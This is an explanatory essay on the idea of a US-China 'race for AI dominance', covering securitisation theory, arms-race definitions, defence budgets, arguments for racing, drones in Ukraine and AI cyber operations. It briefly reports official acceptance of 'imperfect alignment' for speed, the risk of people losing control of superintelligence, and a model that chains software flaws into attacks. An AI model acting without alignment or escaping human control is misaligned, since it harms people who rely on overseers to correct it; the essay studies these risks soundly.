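# The race for AI dominance: how the idea shapes military and civilian decisions, and whether it is sound

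## What it means to treat AI as a race between states

The race for AI dominance is the idea that states, above all the United States and China, are competing for the lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and that one will win and the other lose. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the US defence department (the Pentagon), made the idea military strategy on 9 January 2026, in a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth to senior leaders and commanders. Military AI, Hegseth wrote, "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". In a race, any delay counts as lost ground, even a delay for a safety test. Hegseth reached the same conclusion, telling his staff to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what people intend.

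### The technology

Most of the argument concerns general AI models, which developers train on very large collections of text, images and computer code. These models can answer questions, write software and carry out office tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Chips are physical goods, so a government can try to keep them from a rival, which is much harder to do with ideas.

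Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that would match people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. The stakes of a race depend heavily on what one expects from such systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Only the first, the "dominance doctrine", expects the race to have a permanent winner, because whoever builds superintelligence first would gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The second expects people to lose control of superintelligence, whoever builds it. The third expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power between states.

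A recent change in official American vocabulary has made these distinctions harder to follow. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He told reporters the reason was that "artificial" means fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The new term covers ordinary office assistants as well as hypothetical systems that outthink humanity, so a US official who speaks of leading the world in SI is not claiming that anyone has built superintelligence in the older sense.

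Offices and armies use the same AI models because the models' abilities are general. A model that can summarise a commercial contract can also summarise an intelligence report, and one that writes code for a bank can write it for a drone unit. The Department of War's press release on its January strategy, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, describes projects for both office work and military operations. One gives staff access to commercial frontier models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Another develops AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

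This overlap is why a race in military AI affects civilian policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars mostly decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. But if the army's tools come from commercial companies, a rule that slows those companies can look like a handicap on the army. Hegseth's memorandum describes commercial innovation as fueling the military race.

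### Framing

Framing an issue means presenting it as a certain kind of problem, which makes some responses seem natural and others odd. The same facts about drug addiction can lead people to call for police if it is presented as a crime, or for doctors if it is presented as an illness. Race framing presents AI development as a contest between states, usually the US and China, that one will win and the other will lose. This makes it seem obvious to ask who is ahead and to respond by moving faster.

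Governments also frame AI in other ways. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that China's main economic planning body, writing in the state newspaper *People's Daily*, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The benefits of electricity depend mostly on how widely factories and homes use it, and several countries can do well at once. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI governance in three jurisdictions, found that the European Union treats AI as a product to certify, the US as a system to optimise through markets, and China as infrastructure for the state's social and economic aims. The race is therefore one official American frame among several, and it is most prominent in discussions of national security.

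### Securitisation

Framing can go further and turn a policy question into a question of survival, which scholars of international relations call securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) explains and criticises it. The theory treats calling something a security matter as an action performed with words, like making a promise. A speaker with authority declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the nation. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the speaker can take exceptional measures that break the rules normally binding the government. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has made only a failed "securitising move".

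E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, applies the scheme to France in November 2015. After the attacks in Paris, President François Hollande said that France was at war and that the Islamic State group threatened the whole world. He announced border controls and a state of emergency. Theorists who call this securitisation are describing how a government obtained powers it would not have had in ordinary times. They do not deny that the group existed or organised attacks.

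American statements about AI contain all four elements, some much more clearly than others. One speaker is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. When Gemini arrived on the department's desktops, the Department of War quoted him as saying, "There is no prize for second place in the global race for AI dominance." Michael's office gives his statement authority, but company executives had been making the same case for years. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In the theory's terms, such executives are "functional actors", who shape the story but cannot suspend any rules themselves.

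The threat to survival is harder to find in official statements. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). That is a serious danger, but he did not say there that the country might cease to exist. Neither did Hegseth when he launched the January strategy. He warned that no adversary must be able to use AI to threaten American security or citizens, according to a paraphrase in Asianet Newsable's *US to become AI-first warfighting force to ensure military lead*. People outside government have been blunter. Beall (2025), a witness before a House committee, spoke of "the existential challenge in front of us", and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free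 world was at stake. On a strict reading of the theory, the threat to survival is the weakest element in the American case, because officials tend to imply it through the vocabulary of war rather than state it.

Congress has accepted the claim more plainly than any other audience. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" in the same June article. In *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, Mast and a colleague asked for a law to keep American AI chips out of Chinese hands. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the US National Defense University, describes provisions in both armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill that require the Pentagon to adopt commercial AI, and also require oversight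 of the models.

It is less clear whether Congress is the audience that counts, and the theory offers little help. Stritzel objects that Buzan and his co-authors never settled which audience matters when there are several, or when an audience counts as "persuaded". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that communities across the US have opposed new data centres over electricity demand and utility costs, which suggests that many voters do not put the race above their bills. Stritzel also asks how the theory could work under a dictator, who may not need to persuade anyone. This makes the theory awkward to apply to the Chinese side.

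As for exceptional measures, Hegseth tells officials in his memorandum to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also creates a board that Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes as a "barrier removal SWAT team". The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are rules that do not come from an act of Congress, such as the department's own procedures, but it cannot set aside the law. These measures are unusual for a large bureaucracy, but they fall far short of a state of emergency.

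AI may nonetheless be unusually easy to securitise. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats of this kind meet little resistance, since few people have direct experience of AGI that could contradict an alarming account. Supporters of the race view can fairly reply that an abstract threat may still be real, and that a government that spots one early should say so. Securitisation theory cannot settle this disagreement. It is also not quite neutral, since Wæver has said he prefers "desecuritisation", the return of an issue to normal politics.

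### From 2017 to the summits of 2026

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. The main steps since then are these:

- **2017:** China's State Council, the country's cabinet, publishes a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.
- **2021:** The US National Security Commission on AI, under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warns that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asks for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI.
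- **October 2022:** The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which makes it US policy to sustain and enhance American "dominance" in AI.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*.
- **January 2026:** Hegseth issues the Pentagon memorandum.
- **May, September and November 2026:** Trump meets China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen.

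US policy on the AI "race" changed a good deal from Biden to Trump. Biden's advisers worried that China might reach AGI first and tried to prevent that by withholding chips. David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said that winning meant a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell it abroad.

The summits added some cooperation but did not end the race. In Washington the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. At the end of that summit, Trump told reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", and in October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to keep the country in the lead. At Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control,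 according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two men expect to meet again in December at the G20 in Miami, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes. After the Beijing meeting, Hegseth said he wanted both guardrails and an advantage, and called this a "competing tension", according to Mitchell (2026) in *Hegseth*.

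### Two questions to keep apart

Whether the race claim is true depends on what China is trying to do, how far ahead anyone is, and whether there is a finish line. Even the American government has given very different estimates of the lead. Bessent put it at three to six months in April 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*, and Trump said in September that it was at least a year. Some critics doubt the whole picture. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Who promotes a claim is a reason to check it carefully, but not proof that it is false.

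The belief that states are racing for AI dominance can affect policy even if it is false. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once officials treat AI leadership as a matter of national security, they reduce choices with several legitimate answers to a yes or no on national survival. The belief can also affect decisions in other countries. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its action plan, which opens by placing the US in a race for global dominance. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant said this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If enough of them lose that argument, American claims that China is racing may lead it to start.

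The belief that states are racing for AI dominance could be correct and still lead a government to waive a test it needed, or lead it to fund useful research even if the belief is mistaken. Chinese plans, budgets and models are evidence about whether the belief is correct. Evidence of its effects comes from what governments have bought, waived, regulated and sold in the name of the race.

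## Arms race, technology race and dominance: three different claims

American officials use the word "race" for several things. In an arms race, two or more rivals build up weapons unusually fast in response to one another. In a technology race, they compete to develop or adopt a technology first, whether or not it is a weapon. Dominance is the aim of being so far ahead in AI that no rival can challenge the leader. Each claim needs its own evidence. Military budgets can show whether there is an arms race, but they reveal little about whether American or Chinese factories make better use of AI. Neither military budgets nor factories' use of AI shows whether a lead would last.

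### What makes an arms race

Scholars of war try to distinguish arms races from routine military modernisation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, did this for AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), using Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Under that definition, the rivals must have roughly comparable capabilities, and each must shape its foreign and defence policy largely around the other. Military spending must grow abnormally fast in both countries at the same time, and the rivalry, rather than domestic causes, must drive that growth.

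Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, which may reach 20 or 25%. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most definitions include rapid growth. The standard examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union. A state that only modernises its forces is not in an arms race by this definition, even if it has a particular rival in mind.

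Scharre accepted that the US and China arguably qualify as comparable rivals, but he thought military spending on AI was too low for an arms race. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of over $700 billion. Private investment was much larger, but most of it did not go into weapons, so including it would weaken the case for calling the competition an *arms* race. Scharre also shared the common objection that AI is not itself a weapon.

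Scharre saw military competition in AI as a dangerous security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. If one army automates its decisions to react faster, others may feel they have to follow, even if the automated decisions are bad. He was willing to call this an "arms race in speed", in the looser sense that biologists use for predators and prey. The dispute over the term is therefore partly about whether a speaker means this looser sense or the stricter one.

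### The test repeated with newer figures

Scharre's spending figure is now six years old, and American plans have changed a great deal since. The usual source for total military spending is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026). The Department of War sets out American plans in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) and its briefing slides, the *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). CSIS ChinaPower Project's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* (2015, updated September 2026) covers China's official budget. The figure for Chinese military AI comes from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that examined public contracts from 2020.

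| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Total military spending in 2025 | $954 billion, down 7.5% | about $336 billion, up 7.4% |
| Latest plan for the total | $1,450 billion requested for fiscal 2027; the Pentagon describes its request as an increase of about 42% | official budget of $277 billion for 2026, up 7% before inflation |
| Military AI | $48.9 billion requested for fiscal 2027 | probably more than $1.6 billion a year, judging by 2020 contracts |
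| "Drone Dominance" initiative, or equivalent | $53.6 billion requested for fiscal 2027 | unknown |

The American request for AI and drones is $102.5 billion, about 7% of the total request. That is ten times the share that Scharre reported for 2020, but the earlier figure, a Bloomberg estimate, covered only research and development. The new one includes $14.4 billion for defence against other people's drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, and the Pentagon describes the drone money as a multi-year investment. AI without the drones is about 3.4% of the total request. Almost all of that, $46 billion, is for computing infrastructure. Another $2.4 billion is for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified.

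Congress has also not agreed to the request. The administration placed the entire $102.5 billion in a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. House appropriators called this strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. On 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation would not be the path the following year, though he still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion for defence by "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*. The Senate's own bill of nearly $1.1 trillion contains $6.2 billion, or about 0.6%, for drones and counter-drone systems, although it may also fund other AI projects.

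Much less is known about China, which publishes an annual total but little about how it divides the money. Outside estimates of the total for 2025 are more than a third higher than the official budget, and the CSIS ChinaPower Project notes that the Pentagon gives a range of 32 to 63% higher. The consultancy Long Term Strategy Group estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. None of these figures separates out AI. CSET found that about 1.9% of the public contracts it examined, all from April to November 2020, related to AI or autonomy, and it could estimate only a minimum for spending. Its count would not include secret contracts or later purchases. Even if true spending were ten times that minimum, it would be under 5% of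 SIPRI's estimate for the whole Chinese military.

On the available figures, military AI still does not meet Wallace's definition. American military spending fell in 2025, while China's rose faster than the historical norm but by less than 10%. An American increase of 42% would be well above Wallace's threshold, but an arms race needs two countries, and a single large budget is weak evidence of a spiral. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, described the items in the reconciliation request as "kind of a one time plus up" in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Rivalry with China is also not the only motive. The Department of War promotes the budget partly by saying it will create hundreds of thousands of jobs, which is the kind of domestic cause Wallace wanted to exclude.

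Wallace's test could miss an AI arms race because it looks at total military spending. That made sense for battleships and nuclear missiles, which were expensive enough to move the total, but software and small drones are cheap by comparison. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that if the reconciliation bill failed, he would consider giving up some costly conventional weapons to protect the money for autonomous ones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). If two countries both did this, they could arm against each other with AI as fast as they were able while their total budgets hardly changed. A better test would count the systems each side fields and check whether one side's purchases follow the other's, but China does not publish the necessary numbers.

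### What makes a technology race

Scharre was much more willing to accept that countries are in a technology race, and he thought the stakes could be very high. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose only 7% in Russia, which industrialised late. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. Scharre expected AI, like industrialisation, to bring its larger long-term gains through civilian uses, because higher productivity compounds over time and a richer country can afford a stronger army.

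An arms race is between governments, but most of the competitors in AI are companies. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), points out that these companies seek profit and that the leading ones do not build weapons. The Pentagon's use of commercial models for military work has since made that distinction less clear. Revenue and market share measure a company's success, but CEPA finds little agreement on which statistics matter for a country's strategic advantage. One can count researchers, research budgets, factories, business adoption or military systems in use, and choosing selectively among them can support almost any conclusion. CEPA reads the results as mixed but pointing to an American lead.

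The most direct objection to the race idea is that AI has no finish line. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) compare AI with the space race, which the White House's AI action plan presents as an example to follow. The space race had an obvious end, the Moon landing, but there is always a better AI model to build. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win a lasting victory in a military AI race only by using its lead to disable the other side permanently, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They write that policymakers who have this in mind should say so openly.

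Their other main argument is that knowledge about AI leaks, so a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies can also train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies did this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Sometimes rivals only need to know that something can be done. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model.

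Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies spread slowly. Countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, capital and practical know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. This concession is important because AI depends on such chips. Ideas about how to build a model may spread within months, but the means of running it at scale take longer to spread.

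The lack of a finish line also does not show that being ahead is unimportant. Shipbuilding has no finish line either, but a navy that goes to war has to fight with the ships it has at the time. Arbel and Tokson allow that a lead is worth having and that new weapons can give a temporary advantage, but they reject the idea that a lead justifies any sacrifice. The main exception they discuss is AI that improves itself, which might turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. They expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow this process and let competitors catch up.

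### What dominance could consist of

A person who claims that America dominates AI could mean that it has the best models, that its armed forces use AI most effectively, that its economy does, or that most of the world buys its products. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND make this point in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They divide the competition into five races:

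- **Innovation.** This is the race towards AGI. American companies lead, in part thanks to controls on chip exports, but the best Chinese models are only months behind.
- **National security.** Here the aim is to get AI into armies and intelligence agencies. Kahl and Mitre think slow procurement holds the US back, and that China has an advantage because the state requires civilian companies to share technology with the military.
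- **The economy.** The US excels in software. China leads the world in installing industrial robots and has factories that run day and night without workers.
- **The global technology stack.** This is a competition to supply other countries with chips, data centres, models and standards. American companies concentrate on rich customers, which leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America open to cheaper Chinese systems.
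- **The race to the bottom.** Both countries are tempted to cut corners on safety. Kahl and Mitre want them to avoid this race, and recommend narrow cooperation with China to do so.

The list helps explain why Biden's advisers withheld chips and David Sacks wanted to sell them. The advisers were thinking of the race to innovate, while Sacks was thinking of the technology stack. He said America would be winning if 80% of the world used its technology.

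Kahl and Mitre still call all five of these contests races, though the word seems to fit some better than others. If a Chinese hospital uses AI to read scans more accurately, American patients lose nothing. Market share is closer to a true contest, since a country that buys Chinese data centres has less need for American ones, though many customers could use both. Kahl later went further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). He criticised the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest "with a single finish line and a single victor", and argued that neither country can achieve true dominance in the technology. Even if he is right, either country could still do better or worse in each of the five areas.

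### Three cases

The distinctions are easier to apply to particular projects than to "AI" as a whole. The Pentagon's drone programme comes closest to an arms race, because drones are weapons, they can be counted, and the programme began in response to a rival. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon launched its Replicator initiative in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China, and folded it into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. The administration then asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, all but $1 billion of it through reconciliation. Hegseth told an Army conference in October that the department would deal with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026).

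Even so, the programme shows only what one country is doing, and very fast growth is normal for a programme that starts from almost nothing. The Department of War says it is building on lessons from recent conflicts, and an administration document that MeriTalk quotes lists "rogue states, and non-state actors" as threats alongside near-peer competitors. The US might want many of these drones even if China had none. Calling this an arms race with China would require evidence that each country is buying drones because the other is.

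A general chatbot that soldiers use, by contrast, has to be classified by its task, which lists of purchases seldom describe. The 2027 request includes continued support for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models, MeriTalk reports. A soldier who uses it to summarise a maintenance manual is doing office work. That use belongs to the second of Kahl and Mitre's races, the one for adoption in national security, where training people to use a good model may matter more than having the best one. The use becomes more military if the same model helps to choose targets.

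A civilian data centre is the furthest from an arms race and perhaps the hardest to classify. The same building might run a bank's customer service and train a frontier model that the Pentagon later buys. As an investment it belongs to the technology race, and if it is in the Gulf and runs on American chips, it also counts towards Sacks's 80%. Chinese planners may still see it as a threat if they expect the next frontier model to strengthen the American military, so a security dilemma can arise even though the building contains no weapons. The $46 billion in the Pentagon's request further blurs the line between civilian and military computing, because it would pay for government-owned computing, including centres located with military commands, and for some facilities that contractors own and operate. MeriTalk describes the purpose of the money as building a "sovereign AI arsenal", which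 would consist largely of data centres.

### What official texts claim

Official American texts make all three claims, often within a few lines. Hegseth's January memorandum on military AI comes closest to the language of an arms race when it states that "speed wins". The White House's action plan mostly describes a technology race. As Arbel and Tokson quote it, whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits". That sentence doesn't explain how a large AI industry would lead to military strength. Scharre's examples from the industrial revolution suggest that it may, but in those examples the process took decades and depended on how widely a country used the new machines.

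Politicians also argue in the other direction, from military danger to civilian policy. Vice President JD Vance has worried that pausing AI development for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz used the race with China to argue against European-style rules for AI developers in general, most of whose products have nothing to do with war.

"Dominance" is the loosest of the three terms. In one set of budget slides, the Department of War applies it to drones, ships, twenty-first-century technology and the American military as a whole, which is to keep its dominance "for decades to come". Trump's order of January 2025, quoted in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, uses the word "sustain", which implies that America is already dominant in AI. But Bessent estimated in April that America's lead was three to six months, which fits a close technology race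 far better than dominance.

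## The argument for racing, and whether AI decides military power

Most official calls to speed up AI rest on the same argument, though few speakers set it out in full. It has five premises:

1. Advanced AI gives a country great military and economic power.
2. The country that leads in AI gains an advantage that lasts.
3. China is competing for the same lead and would use it to harm others.
4. Moving too slowly is more dangerous than moving too fast.
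5. If one side held back, its rival would not do the same.

The conclusion is that governments should make speed in AI their first priority. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, states both premises 1 and 2 in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It says that whichever country leads in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor" and profit far into the century. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the commission went on to recommend a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

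### Four versions of the argument

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) made the most cautious of the well-known cases for racing in 2021. Its *Final Report* warned that the American armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster, and that China could become the world leader in AI in the same period. Its main military claim was that people would not be able to react fast enough to AI-directed cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles, so defending against them without AI would be "an invitation to disaster".

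This case needs premises 1 and 3, but only a weak form of premise 2. The commissioners spoke of "first-mover advantages" rather than permanent victory, and they rejected the comparison with the Moon race. They also attached conditions to premise 4: better testing of AI weapons, a public commitment that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and talks with rivals about how AI affects stability in a crisis. Their remedy was largely money and skilled people. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for federal AI research "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions to follow.

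Leopold Aschenbrenner's version of the argument depends on superintelligence. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He used the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how decisive such a lead could be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with much better technology beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He likened the coalition's advantage to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leader find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could fire them.

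Aschenbrenner's argument needs all five premises, most of them in a strong form. He expected China to catch up by building power plants faster and stealing American algorithms, and he expected treaties to fail because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking one. But he wanted a lead of about two years so that the US could slow down and use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months once AI had begun to improve itself. He wrote that a lead of only two months would leave no margin for safety. His forecasts have had mixed results. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where Aschenbrenner expected tighter security but Washington has loosened export controls.

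Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" for a coalition of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would press its adversaries with military superiority and offer them a share in the benefits of AI, until even the worst of them would do better to accept the bargain than to keep competing. Amodei thought a temporary lead might be enough, so his argument needs a weaker version of premise 2 than Aschenbrenner's, but he has to assume that a government that has fallen behind will make a deal rather than risk holding out. The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the whole plan in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests.

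Anthropic, Amodei's company, updated the argument in *2028* (2026). It estimated that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal. *2028* also shared Arbel and Tokson's objection to the word "race" and warned that a close contest would push companies to release models with too little testing. Amodei stated premise 5 in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, writing that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". In September, however, he called for slower progress in AI, MeriTalk reported.

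The Pentagon's version of the argument has the fewest premises. In the Department of War's January memorandum, Hegseth predicted that AI would "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade", which is the military half of premise 1. He also judged delay riskier than imperfect alignment, which is premise 4. He did not claim that anyone would win permanently, and the unclassified text refers to "adversaries" without naming China. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, supplied premise 5 in September when he described calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament".

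### Whether the conclusion follows

If all five premises are true, whether governments should put speed first depends mostly on what premise 4 means. It could mean that moving slowly is worse than moving fast once every danger is counted. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, but premise 4 nearly restates it, so anyone who worries about accidents will ask for a separate argument for the premise. Premise 4 could also mean only that falling behind China is worse than fielding some flawed systems. That is easier to believe, but it leaves out other dangers.

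*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes three such dangers, which would exist even if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world. The US might race and lose, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI, in which case no country would win. The danger of war grows with the strength of premises 1 and 2, because the more decisive a lead would be, the more reason a country has to attack before its rival gets one. Aschenbrenner accepted this and wrote that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous".

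The conclusion also assumes that building faster is the best way to stay ahead. Two of the four versions put at least as much weight on other methods. Aschenbrenner's most urgent request was for American companies to guard their secrets, since a country that can steal each advance benefits when its rival builds faster. Amodei wanted to deny chips to China. A government could do both without shortening safety tests.

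The best reply is that a government waiting for proof that AI decides wars may not get it until it has lost one. Schmidt and Work quote Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and have often lost that freedom by the time they know enough. The risk of waiting is a good reason to prepare early, by training people and building data centres, but a weaker reason to deploy a particular system before anyone knows whether it works.

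### Drones in Ukraine

Premise 1 is easier to test than the others, because armies already use AI in combat. Supporters of the race argument often point to Ukraine, where cheap drones have transformed the fighting. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said drones now carry out more than 95% of battlefield strikes. Their share of casualties is lower. Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026 and attributed 32,739 of them, about 70%, to drones, according to *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Kyiv Independent, 2026). Russia has largely stopped sending tanks into assaults, because drones can hit them up to 20 kilometres from the front.

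Drones are also very cheap for what they do. The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drone warfare, put the average cost of killing or wounding one Russian soldier this autumn at $1,050, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). All these numbers come from the Ukrainian side. Ukrainian units also have a reason to claim as many hits as they can, because confirmed hits earn them points that they exchange for drones and other equipment, though the defence ministry says it requires video of each hit.

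More importantly, these figures measure drones rather than AI. Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones, and a small percentage seem to have AI guidance, though McAuliffe notes in *Lethal algorithms* that reliable numbers do not exist. In most AI-guided drones, a person picks the target and the software takes over near the end of the flight. One Ukrainian package steers the drone through its last 500 metres. This helps the drone reach its target even if the enemy jams its radio link to the pilot. In November 2025, for example, a Ukrainian drone lost its link and still hit the Russian tank that its operator had chosen.

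A few systems go further. Russia's V2U drone can select and attack targets on its own after launch, and versions from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator. Some Ukrainian claims of full autonomy are less certain, because the drones may have been following a programmed route. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia after people chose the general area and software chose the exact point to strike.

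The V2U gives only partial support to the race argument. It suggests that AI can make a weapon harder to stop, as premise 1 predicts. But Russia is not one of the leaders in AI, and by Anthropic's account only the US and China have well-funded laboratories working near the frontier. Ukrainian analysts found an Nvidia computer inside the V2U, and the software it needs to recognise vehicles is far simpler than a frontier model. If a country well behind the leaders can field one of the most autonomous drones in the war, this kind of military power does not depend much on who has the best models.

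### Cyber operations and intelligence

Finding software flaws is a better case for the race argument, because success depends directly on the quality of the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine several of them into an attack without human help. Using it, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

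The Firefox figure is a count of repairs, but an attacker could use many of the same flaws to break in, and whoever has such a model first can look for them before the defenders do. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built the model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. It expects governments to start using new abilities of this kind "in weeks, not years". That speed is plausible for cyber operations, which need no factory and few extra troops.

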